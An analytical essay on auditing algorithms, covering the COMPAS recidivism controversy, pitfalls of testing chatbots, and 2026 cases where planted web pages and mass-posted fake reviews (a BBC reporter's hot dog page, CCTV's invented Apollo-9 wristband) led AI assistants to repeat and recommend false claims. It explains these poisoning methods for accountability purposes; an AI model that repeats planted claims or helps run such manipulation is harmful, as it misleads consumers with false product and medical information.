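COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, now called Equivant, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. On 23 May 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in ProPublica that software for predicting future criminals was biased against black people. Their article, *Machine Bias*, opened with Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old in Florida. She and a friend had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Police arrested both girls for burglary and petty theft.

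One of the journalists recalled in The Markup's *Investigations and Tools* that the investigation took two years. Much of the work was record-keeping, which ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes in detail. The reporters chose Broward County because it used COMPAS in deciding whom to release before trial and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and they kept the 11,757 with pretrial scores. They then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found matching errors in 3.75%.

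For most of the analysis, the reporters defined a reoffender as anyone arrested again within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide. They believed this left 7,214 people with enough follow-up. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

The false positive rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but had a higher-risk score, was 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have a low score (48%, compared with 28% of black defendants).

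ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. This figure is less reliable than the error rates because the regression grouped defendants into three broad age brackets. Age was the strongest predictor of the score, so an age difference within a bracket can look like an effect of race.

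One problem came mostly from how Broward County used the software. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county didn't use it. Among people with high scores, 61% of the men reoffended but only 48% of the women, so the same score overstated the risk that women would reoffend. Someone who tested only the software would have missed this.

Northpointe replied with a 37-page critique, arguing mainly that black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were about equally likely to reoffend, a property statisticians call predictive parity. ProPublica's own tables support this, showing that 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) reports that other critics checked each score from 1 to 10 and found COMPAS well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were about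 equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race.

Northpointe also objected to grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica's reporters replied in *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the racial gap widens when only high scores count as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high risk. The reporters acknowledged one error, overlapping time periods for four of the 10,985 people in one analysis, which did not change the result.

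### How both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two sets of findings are compatible. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 30% of people with a low score reoffend, so a score indicates the same risk in either group. But group A has more people with high scores and a higher overall rate of reoffending.

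| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, reoffend | 360 | 180 |
| High score, do not reoffend | 240 | 120 |
| Low score, reoffend | 120 | 210 |
| Low score, do not reoffend | 280 | 490 |
| Share of the group that reoffends | 48% | 39% |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low scorers who reoffend | 30% | 30% |
| False positives: non-reoffenders with a high score | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
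| False negatives: reoffenders with a low score | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

Northpointe's defence corresponds to the rows for high and low scorers, and ProPublica's accusation to the last two. The invented error rates come out close to the real ones, although the score treats nobody differently for belonging to either group. The general relationship is

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR),$$

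where $FPR$ and $FNR$ are the false positive and false negative rates, $p$ is the share of the group that reoffends, and $PPV$ is the share of high scorers who do. If two groups have the same $PPV$ but different values of $p$, at least one of the error rates has to differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

Making the error rates equal creates a different disparity between the groups. Suppose the tool wrongly flagged 30% of non-reoffenders and missed 40% of reoffenders in both groups. A high score would then mean a 65% chance of reoffending in group A but 56% in group B, so a judge who treated high scores the same in both groups would be harsher on group B than the evidence justified.

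In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any tool with predictive parity would have shown some imbalance in error rates. That doesn't settle whether COMPAS was unfair. She considers fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and she calculated how unequal errors affect people when high scores bring harsher treatment. For example, if a higher-risk score added 12 months to every sentence, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants in the same group.

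Both sides measured reoffending by arrests, so neither side's figures can show how much of the difference in reoffending rates comes from policing. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference does, and a score can still be perfectly calibrated to those rates. *Machine Bias* was right about the errors, but its claim of bias depended on a definition of fairness that reasonable critics rejected.

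### The mistake in ProPublica's data

Researchers on fairness in machine learning adopted ProPublica's published data as a standard test set. Three years after its publication, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a serious mistake in it. The criminal records ended around 1 April 2016, so people the county scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica had dropped these people unless they had reoffended. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

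The main finding still held, because a false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. The false negative rates barely changed either. The mistake did inflate the share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended, the statistic Northpointe had relied on. Chouldechova's rates of 51% and 39% come from the same data and are presumably too high as well.

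Barenstein could find the error because the reporters had released their working files. Viewers of a hidden-camera segment have nothing comparable to check.

### What the courts did with COMPAS

In July 2016, about two months after the story, Wisconsin's highest court ruled on the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors said the defendant, Eric Loomis, had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the score as one reason for ruling out probation. One of his objections was that he could not challenge the accuracy of a formula the company kept secret.

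Loomis lost his challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep considering the score, provided that it did not determine whether an offender went to prison or how severe the sentence was. Judges must also receive written warnings about the tool's shortcomings, according to EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016). Loomis had begun his challenge before ProPublica published its story, but the story may have influenced the warnings.

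Nine years later, Wisconsin's probation and parole agents were still using COMPAS. They supervised 63,618 people in June 2025, and the tool's scores determined the level of supervision, subject to a review, according to the Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Supervision is closer to the tool's original purpose than sentencing is. Still, an investigation that helped start a field of research did not get the tool withdrawn in Wisconsin. Part of the reason is probably that the customers are public agencies, so a defendant who distrusts the score can't choose a different tool.

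### How a test can mislead

The COMPAS reporters had a fixed set of scores to examine, but reporters can ask a chatbot anything, so their choice of questions can decide the result. If a reporter writes ten prompts and three produce bad answers, the true failure rate for such prompts could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. With 300 failures in 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to 27% to 33%. Both ranges are valid only if the prompts are a fair sample of what people ask. Using more prompts doesn't correct the bias if the reporter kept only those that had failed in rehearsal.

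Reporters can use hand-picked prompts to prove that a failure is possible, but not to measure how common it is or to show that one company's product is worse than another's.

An AI assistant may answer the same question differently each time, which can tempt reporters to keep asking until they get a bad answer. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer 2% of the time, a reporter who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. A screenshot doesn't show how often that answer occurs, so reporters should state how many times they asked. The company, in turn, may be tempted to ask once, get a good answer and say it cannot reproduce the problem.

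The product can also change during the test. Diakopoulos notes that Google typically alters its search algorithm 500 to 600 times a year. Websites also run experiments, so two simulated customers may see different pages for reasons unrelated to what the reporter varied. Reporters can limit the problem by sending all the queries at the same time. They can also repeat the first batch at the end to see whether the answers have changed.

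Some testers examine the wrong version of the product. Michael Keller, then at The Daily Beast, wanted to know which misspelled words the iPhone would not correct, including "abortion" and "rape". He first used a programming interface that let him check a whole dictionary automatically, but it failed to correct some words that the phone did correct. He had to write scripts that typed on simulated iPhones as a person would. Chatbot testers face the same problem in 2026, because a result from ChatGPT's fast setting may not hold for the slower one, which searches the web far more.

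### Legal risks and the danger of a manual

Reporters lack the access rights that the Digital Services Act gives to appointed auditors, and a company's terms may forbid them from testing its algorithms at all. Software licences typically ban reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions from its behaviour, so a reporter may have to break a contract to get the story. Columbia Journalism Review reported in 2014 that Helen Nissenbaum, a New York University professor, had suggested that legislators limit what terms of service can demand.

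Reporters who test algorithms may fear the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, because violating it can lead to prison. Andrew Auernheimer received a 41-month sentence over a script that collected customers' private information from a public AT&T website. An appeals court threw out the conviction in 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. Asking a chatbot questions is much easier to defend than collecting strangers' private data. A cautious newsroom may still drop a test on its lawyers' advice, and nobody can tell how many stories have been lost that way.

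Publishing the method also carries a risk, because spammers can manipulate a ranking with the same details that other reporters need to repeat a test. The risk is acute for planted web pages, since a clear account of how to fool an assistant also shows others how to do it. Diakopoulos advised weighing the public benefit against the likely harm. Reporters can reduce the harm by giving the company the full details before publication and printing only what readers need to believe the result.

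## One flaw exposed twice in 2026: false product claims in chatbot answers

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a false web page about himself, and within a day ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating its claims. In March CCTV's 315 gala showed Chinese assistants recommending a wristband that did not exist. Both cases exposed the same weakness, because these assistants build answers from pages they find on the web. But the broadcasters blamed different people, and the responses in China and the West also differed.

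### A hot dog champion

Germain began investigating after Lily Ray, a search optimization consultant, told him that companies were changing what AI tools say by posting articles on their own websites. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he tried this himself on his personal site, which gets little traffic. His article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. He put himself first, ahead of some imaginary reporters and some real ones who had let him use their names.

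The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini chatbot and the AI Overviews summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not, though its search may have missed the page.

Germain chose a silly subject to get attention, and because he thought it might be unethical to have AI tools call him the best technology reporter. The choice also made the test easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data on search interest in the topic is a flat line, so his page had practically no competition. He showed that the assistants would repeat a lone unsupported claim, but getting them to prefer a false claim to good information is harder.

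### The Apollo-9 wristband

CCTV's test came closer to that. According to the broadcaster's text, reproduced in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”*, an industry insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop. It cost 39.9 yuan, or about $5, according to the blogger aritang. The insider entered details of an imaginary smart wristband, the Apollo-9, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles with made-up customer feedback and scores, and posted two of them through accounts the insider had prepared.

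Two hours later, the insider asked one assistant what the Apollo-9 was like. It repeated the slogans and recommended the wristband for older people and health enthusiasts, drawing on an article posted that morning.

In the second stage, the insider used Liqing to post 11 articles over three days: eight fake expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. The insider then asked for health wristband recommendations without naming the Apollo-9, and two assistants listed it near the top.

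The second result is more worrying. When asked about the Apollo-9 by name, an assistant can find only the planted articles, much as with the hot dogs. A general request for a wristband should bring up plenty of pages about real products, yet the invented one still ranked high. Some English-language coverage conflated the two stages. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that two models were recommending the product within hours, but according to CCTV that took three days.

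CCTV did not name the assistants, so viewers could not know which ones to avoid. It also did not say how many it had tried. Two failures out of two would suggest an industry-wide problem, while two out of ten would suggest that most companies already had a defence.

Both tests exposed members of the public to false claims. Some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9 wristband a day after the broadcast, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers*, a reprint from The Straits Times. Nobody could buy the wristband, but its advertised features included a needle-free blood glucose monitor, and a false claim about a medical feature is riskier than one about a hot dog contest.

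### What the trade sells

The manager of one GEO firm told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any platform. He said the firm had to keep publishing because the assistants' algorithms changed every week. Prices start at 299 yuan (about $40) for a basic package, according to aritang. China Media Project cites three-month subscriptions for up to 32,800 yuan.

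Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) describes how a typical job works. The seller agrees with the client on which assistants and search terms to target, then writes the material and places it on news sites and personal accounts. The seller asks the assistants the same questions before and after this work, and has basically delivered if a brand that was missing at first now appears with the intended description. Many of the buyers are small or new brands that can't afford conventional advertising. Makers of health products and cosmetics are also keen, because their margins are high and their industry standards are loose.

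Much of this is ordinary marketing, but some of the content is false. One obscure liquor brand published articles on small websites claiming that it scored higher overall than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits, and several assistants then listed it in their top ten. Other sellers have invented doctors at leading hospitals. Sellers also attack their clients' competitors. Li, who runs Liqing through the company Lisi Culture Media, told CCTV's reporter that a firm that couldn't raise its own ranking could still plant "poison" about a rival.

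Vendors also target investors. Caixin Global reports that they meet listed companies before earnings announcements to plan what shareholders will see in assistants' answers. The vendors charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter and guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask about the results will see the company's version.

Nobody seems to know how large the trade is. The research firm iiMedia put China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025. Global Info Research expects the GEO market, apparently worldwide, to grow 33% a year to $7.3 billion in 2031, which implies only about $1.3 billion in 2025. The two firms must be counting different things.

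Western companies do the same. Germain found that AI gave a medical product glowing reviews based on a fake study posted by a company, and gave financial advice taken from sponsored articles. He also cited a study of searches for the "best" product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first.

### Sellers or AI companies

CCTV blamed the sellers. It let several of them boast on camera and criticised the websites that publish hundreds of paid articles a day for a few dozen yuan each. The developers whose assistants passed the advertising on to consumers come across as victims.

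Germain blamed the AI companies, which in his view had released these tools without basic safety checks. Search experts told him that such simple tricks no longer worked on ordinary search engines. When he contacted Google and OpenAI, they said they knew about the problem and were working on it.

Both are partly right, since a seller writes the false page and the developer decides how much weight its assistant gives to an unknown website. But small GEO firms, like the robocall companies, have little reputation to lose, and the gala may have brought them customers. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the business had never gone away and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Sellers had changed their wording, so a firm that once offered to influence an assistant's answers might now offer "source management".

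ByteDance has far more to lose, since its chatbot Doubao, the most popular in China, had about 155 million weekly users in December 2025. But CCTV had accused no developer by name, so none had to explain a specific failure. Cheng reports that ByteDance said such systems did not affect Doubao, while Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. Alibaba's statement could be true even if Qwen had recommended the Apollo-9, because an assistant can reason well from a page that contains false claims.

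### China's response

Other companies in the 2026 gala faced inspectors or suspension orders by the next day. Neither Cheng's article two days after the broadcast nor Beijing Youth Daily's long follow-up in June mentions any penalty for Lisi Culture Media.

Fu Zhong, a former prosecutor, told the newspaper that authorities had pursued relatively few cases of AI poisoning. He thought the law was clear, since the test is whether the information is false. But in his view, such cases require knowledge of law, media and online platforms, and local enforcement officers are still learning about the practice. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, said evidence was a difficulty, because each planted article may look like ordinary advertising and an assistant that gives a distorted answer one day may give a normal one the next.

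China had no rules specifically for GEO, but several general laws apply, including the Advertising Law, which requires advertisements to be recognisable as such. In *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, Ge (2026) argues that existing law can handle GEO if officials judge each type by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality. The Apollo-9 articles would fail that test because their claims were false.

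Two national campaigns followed the broadcast within seven weeks. On 23 April the market regulator announced six months of action on internet advertising, according to GMT8 Press' *Crack down on Internet advertising illegal activities strongly reflected by the masses* (2026). A week later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first phase covered data poisoning, along with unregistered models, unsafe training data and poor labelling of AI content.

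The gala probably made AI-generated advertising a more urgent issue, but the market regulator had already called it a major challenge in late January, according to CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel. The internet regulator's campaign also had many other targets. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of literary classics and low-grade "digital swill".

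Some developers introduced safeguards. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao has several layers of filtering and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature, but gives no measurements from before and after the gala. According to Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association, DeepSeek ranks government sites, central media, registered brand sites and reports by authoritative institutions first, followed by licensed local and trade media. It treats personal accounts without a news licence as high-risk.

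This ranking would probably have kept the Apollo-9 out of chatbot answers, since it appeared only on such accounts. But a GEO seller told Beijing Youth Daily that it also buys space on news sites because AI models give them more weight. Ranking sources therefore makes poisoning more expensive but does not stop it.

### Consumer protection and political control

Ranking sources also lets someone decide which ones count, and China Media Project sees a political purpose in the campaign against AI poisoning. Its director, David Bandurski, points out that the warnings began before the gala. In November 2025, a journal under People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, linked data poisoning in government AI systems to "hostile forces". In December, the Ministry of State Security warned about models biased toward Western perspectives. Four days before the gala, senior political adviser Miao Wei wrote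 in People's Daily about "model poisoning" and "value infiltration", a term associated with fears of Western influence.

Bandurski considers Miao's article and the gala segment parts of one campaign directed from the top. He compares it to earlier drives to "purify" the internet, in which the state used real harms to justify restrictions that could go too far. The security language continued afterwards. Datayuan's *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, an article on the poisoning trade, cites a post in which State Security accuses hostile foreign groups of using GEO to spread rumours.

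The argument is more convincing about the campaign than about the broadcast. CCTV's text covers merchants, consumers and GEO sellers, and does not mention foreign enemies or ideology. Bandurski also acknowledges that the consumer harm is real, and Germain found similar abuses in countries that had no such campaign.

Several Chinese experts want the government to draw up a "white list" of trusted sources for AI models to prefer. News industry figures suggest basing it on the internet regulator's existing list of approved news outlets. Such a list would keep out many fake reviews, but it could also hide a patient's complaint about a hospital or a blogger's report on a corrupt official. A government that wants both honest product advice and control over political information would have no reason to choose a narrower remedy. Established media would benefit too, and a department head at the People's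 Daily website told Beijing Youth Daily that developments since the gala were good news for them.

### Google calls its change a clarification

On 15 May 2026, about three months after the hot dog test, Google changed the opening of its search spam policies to count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. The previous opening did not mention AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Sites that break the policies may rank lower or disappear from the results.

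ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* presents the edit as a tightening of policy after Germain's experiment, but in its changelog, Google says it made the edit to clarify that the policies covered all of Google Search. PPC Land (2026) agrees that the edit added no new rules. Ticong's *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (2026) reports that Google said it had already been enforcing the policies.

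If that is true, the rules already applied when AI Overviews repeated the hot dog page, and Google needed better detection rather than a new rule. The edit does not address detection. The listed offences include generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, which fits Liqing's output well. A single handwritten page containing a lie is harder to catch, although Google can act against any spam it finds.

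As worded, the policy covers Google Search but not the Gemini chatbot, which had also repeated Germain's claim. It threatens the people who publish misleading pages, much as CCTV did, and does not commit Google to giving accurate answers.

### Why a correct answer about the Apollo-9 proves little

Most Chinese chatbots were soon telling users that the Apollo-9 was not real. This may not have required a fix, according to aritang, because news reports about the hoax far outnumbered the planted articles after the gala. An assistant that still summarised whatever it found would now get the answer right.

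A correct answer about the Apollo-9 is only weak evidence that a company has fixed the flaw. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that it has. A repaired assistant would answer correctly 99% of the time, and an unrepaired one, helped by the news coverage, 95% of the time. A correct answer then raises the tester's estimate only to about 21%.

A newly invented product is a much more informative test than one already reported on, because there has been no news coverage of it. In a hypothetical case where a repaired assistant rejects such a product 90% of the time and an unrepaired one 30%, one rejection raises the estimated probability that the assistant has been repaired from 20% to 43%. Rejections of three unrelated products raise it to 87%.

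According to the blog aritang, a creator on the Chinese video site Bilibili ran such a test the day after the gala by repeating the attack with a different fake product, and the AI models passed on the false claims again. The blog names neither the creator nor the assistants, so the report is weak evidence. Even if it is accurate, a developer could hardly change how its assistant selects sources in one day.

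In the West, Germain had also written a page about imaginary traffic police skilled at hula hooping. After his BBC story came out, a Scientific American journalist searched for the best of them while interviewing him, and Google's AI Overview described two of the invented officers. So Google still had not solved the general problem.

Another attempt failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page claiming she had beaten Germain at a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool she tested still called him the champion. Germain said this was because more pages mentioned his claim by then, including the BBC article that called it false. An assistant can thus reject a new lie because an older one has more coverage, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the assistant has a defence either.

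### Tests in the autumn

In October, researchers reported planting another false claim. They posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and within a week four tools that search the English-language web cited it (Southern, 2026, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*). Their attempts on other topics mostly failed, which would fit the hot dog result if those topics already had many competing pages.

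The company Podqi tested where chatbots send shoppers, without planting any content itself. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Risky sites, such as shops posing as real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, and smaller brands were affected most. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

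These figures show that bad shopping advice was still common nine months after Germain's story. They can't show whether the assistants had improved since February, because there was no earlier round of the same test and fake shops are a somewhat different problem from fake reviews. In China, Yicai's *起底GEO黑灰产业链* (2026) reported in late September that deceptive GEO was still rampant, about a month after the internet regulator's campaign was due to end. It also said that 70% of medium and large companies had included GEO, honest or not, in their marketing budgets.

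An AI assistant's mistakes cost more once it can make purchases. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a November test of nine AI models over 6,156 shopping runs, in which the models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Only Claude Opus never bought it. After the gala, industry experts had told China Daily that the problem was structural and not a flaw in any single model. Manic's result weakens that excuse, because all nine models faced the same kind of trap and one consistently avoided it.

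## How publicity becomes a cost to a company

CCTV did not say which assistants had recommended the Apollo-9 wristband, so viewers could not punish the companies responsible by switching to a rival. Even when an exposé names a company, the publicity harms it only if customers, investors, lenders, suppliers, staff or officials react. Researchers have measured several of these reactions, though mostly in industries older than AI.

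The reactions to an exposé overlap. A company's share price falls because investors expect lost sales, fines and higher borrowing costs, so adding those later losses to the drop in share price would count them twice.

### What a share price can show

Sales would be the most direct measure of a customer revolt, but companies seldom publish them week by week. Share prices are public and change within minutes, so many studies use those. The researcher estimates how the share would have moved on an ordinary day and compares that with what happened:

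$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t}),$$

where $R_t$ is the share's return on day $t$, $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return that day, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the share tracked the market over some earlier period. The result, $AR_t$, is the abnormal return, the part of a share price movement that the market's general movement does not explain. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market and $\alpha$ is zero. If it falls 5.9% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −4.7%.

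After the 2025 gala, shares in Winner Medical fell 5.9%, Yicai Global reported, although its Purcotton brand had denied any involvement. Shares in Langsha, an underwear maker that promised to cooperate with regulators, fell only 1.1%. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. They also reflect investors' fears, and investors can be wrong about what each company did.

### Dearer money after the gala

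Lenders and suppliers react more slowly than shareholders. Dou, Li and Huang (2025), in *产品质量信任危机与企业融资约束*, examined whether the gala makes it harder for companies to raise money. They identified the businesses CCTV had exposed since 2007 and the listed companies connected with them, then assembled 26,710 sets of annual company accounts from 2007 to 2021, leaving out banks and property companies.

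They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. The outcome was an index of financing constraints that combines a company's cash flow, dividends, cash holdings, debt and market valuation. A company with a high score probably struggles to raise outside money.

After exposure, the index rose by 0.167 more at affected firms than at the others. This average effect is statistically solid but small, at about 0.08 of the index's standard deviation (2.125). It was about the same for state-owned firms (0.165) as for private ones (0.183), which suggests that state ownership offers little protection.

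Other figures in the study show where the pressure came from. Financing expenses rose by about 0.2 percentage points of total liabilities, and suppliers gave less credit and for shorter periods. Return on assets fell by 0.4 percentage points. Affected firms also received about one extra official penalty a year for every ten firms. Institutional investors cut their holdings by about 1.1 percentage points, though this result is only weakly significant.

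The main difficulty is which companies count as affected. About a fifth of the sample does, far more companies than CCTV has ever named, because the group includes the exposed firms' parents, subsidiaries, suppliers and customers, as well as listed companies in the same industry and region. Including business partners makes sense. When a scandal broke in 2022 over cabbage pickled in earthen pits, shares in the noodle makers Master Kong and Uni-President, which had orders with the exposed factories, were down more than 5% at one point.

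But an average over such a broad group is a poor measure of the harm to the company named in the exposé. If named companies made up a tenth of the affected observations and suffered all of the damage, their index would have risen by 1.67, a severe effect, compared with 0.167 if every company had suffered equally. Dou and colleagues report that their result held when they separated ownership, supply and regional links, but the ownership category still groups the owner of an exposed brand with companies that merely share a minor shareholder with it.

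Deterrence also depends on how widely the damage spreads. If a company pays more for credit because its neighbour cheated, it does so however well it behaved itself. The damage gives companies a reason to be honest only to the extent that the guilty lose more than the innocent, although honest firms that share the damage do have a motive to police their suppliers.

The study also measures financing rather than conduct. A company that can no longer borrow cheaply might repair its product to win lenders back or cut spending on quality control to save cash, and the index would look the same in either case.

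### What good public relations buys

The index rose less at firms that discussed quality more with investors on the stock exchanges' question-and-answer sites, and more at firms with heavy negative coverage. Firms with several lines of business, high social responsibility scores or larger government subsidies also suffered less. The subsidy result is a problem for the gala because it suggests that officials can soften a penalty that state television has triggered.

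Dou and colleagues conclude that none of these advantages removes the cost entirely, though their estimates suggest that customer satisfaction may come close. Firms without a favourable mark for customer satisfaction saw a rise of 0.175, while the figures for firms with one imply a change close to zero.

A company that answers many questions about quality may have made a real repair or may just be good at answering questions. The study cannot separate the two, so it cannot show which one the market is rewarding. Suppose a publicity campaign costs 2 million yuan and saves 10 million in financing costs, while a real repair costs 8 million and saves 12 million. The campaign leaves the company 8 million better off and the repair only 4 million, so the company has a financial reason to choose the campaign over the repair. If lenders expected someone to retest the product and publish the result,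 a campaign without a repair would save nothing, and the repair would become the better choice.

### An agency that used television as leverage

Companies sometimes learn that exposure is coming and can still avoid it by giving in. *Strategic Public Shaming* (Zhang, 2018) describes how China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, exploited this. At the time, the commission handled antitrust cases about pricing, and the law let it decide whether and when to reveal an investigation. Zhang studied ten completed investigations that involved listed companies, 95 companies in all, and interviewed officials and lawyers.

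The agency usually said nothing publicly about an investigation until it announced its decision, except to confirm one that a company had already disclosed. In three cases where it had met strong resistance, it went to state media while the investigation was still open. It used CCTV against the carriers China Telecom and China Unicom, People's Daily against gold retailers in Shanghai, and both against makers of infant formula. The carriers, for example, had support from other ministries, and officials told Zhang they hoped public anger would make it harder for those ministries to intervene.

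The formula case allows a comparison between companies because the agency was investigating eight of them for the same practice, controlling the prices shops charged for their products. On 1 July 2013, CCTV named only Biostime. The next day, People's Daily named several others but left out three.

| Company | Named by | Fine, as share of relevant revenue | Abnormal return over three days |
|---|---|---|---|
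| Biostime | CCTV and People's Daily | 6% | −22% |
| Mead Johnson | People's Daily | 4% | −5% |
| Abbott | People's Daily | 3% | −2% |
| Dumex (Danone) | People's Daily | 3% | −1% |
| Wyeth (Nestlé) | People's Daily | None | 0% |
| Fonterra | Neither | 3% | 0% |
| Meiji | Neither | None | 0% |
| Beingmate | Neither | None | +11% |

An official told Zhang that the amount of publicity depended on how well a company cooperated, not on how serious its conduct was. Biostime's case fits this explanation, since it had defended itself the most fiercely. The other cases in the table fit less well. Wyeth escaped a fine by volunteering important evidence, but People's Daily still named it. Abbott and Fonterra both cooperated and were fined at the same rate, but only Abbott appeared in the newspaper.

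Biostime lost about 4.39 billion yuan of market value in those three trading days, 27 times its eventual fine of 162.9 million yuan. Nine of the 22 percentage points of the loss came on the last trading day before CCTV's report, so the broadcast cannot have caused them unless the news leaked. But the three-day window leaves out an abnormal return of −19% on the next day. Over seven days the loss was 37%.

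Not all of this loss is reputational. Investors may have been worried about a large fine, forced price cuts, lost customers or a loss of political favour, and Zhang does not try to separate these fears. When the agency fined Biostime that August, at the highest rate in the case, the company's shares had an abnormal return of +7% for the day, apparently because investors had expected worse.

Biostime and Beingmate both sold mainly infant formula, and only in mainland China. While Biostime's shares fell, Beingmate's had abnormal returns of 7%, 5% and 10% on three successive days, probably because investors expected it to take customers from its rivals and did not know that the agency was investigating it too. The gain began to reverse when Beingmate admitted its involvement. An exposé of one offender can therefore benefit another. If a broadcaster tests only one chatbot and finds a fault that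 all chatbots share, users may switch to another chatbot with the same fault.

The share prices of most of the multinationals barely moved. Mead Johnson, which got almost 31% of its revenue from China, was the only foreign company to suffer a significant loss. Abbott got about 5% of its revenue there. By the same reasoning, a scandal about one AI product would be hard to see in the share price of a company as diversified as Alphabet, even if it drove away many of that product's users. Share prices are a better measure of damage when a company sells little besides the product involved.

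Lawyers used these cases to warn clients against a vigorous defence, and carmakers in a later investigation cut the prices of spare parts before the agency had ruled. Yielding to the agency is different from obeying the law, because the threat works just as well against a company with a good defence. The threat can also leave the public with less information, since the agency rewards cooperation with silence. The head of the antitrust bureau acknowledged on television that it had kept many cases quiet because companies feared a "double penalty."

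### Harm to people who are not customers

Armour and colleagues could separate reputational losses from fines and compensation because, between 2001 and 2011, British financial regulators normally announced the misconduct and any payments on the same day, after the investigation was over. The researchers found 40 cases with no earlier leak and no other company news within a day of the announcement. They subtracted the payments from the fall in market value and treated the rest as reputational loss.

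In 26 of the cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for instance by selling unsuitable mortgage products. Those companies lost 2.62% of their value over three days. Fines and compensation came to 0.31%, which leaves a reputational loss of 2.31%. The shares did not recover over the next ten days. The other 14 companies had harmed outsiders, through weak checks against money laundering or failures to report trades, and their shares rose by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Their fines were larger as a share of company value, so the size of the fine does not explain the difference.

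This is because customers whose bank has sold bad products to people like them will want better terms or another bank, while a bank's failure to spot a money launderer gives them no new reason to worry about their own savings. The estimate for harm to outsiders is imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases, and the average loss could be nearly 2%. But the gap between the two groups is statistically significant, and earlier American studies found the same pattern.

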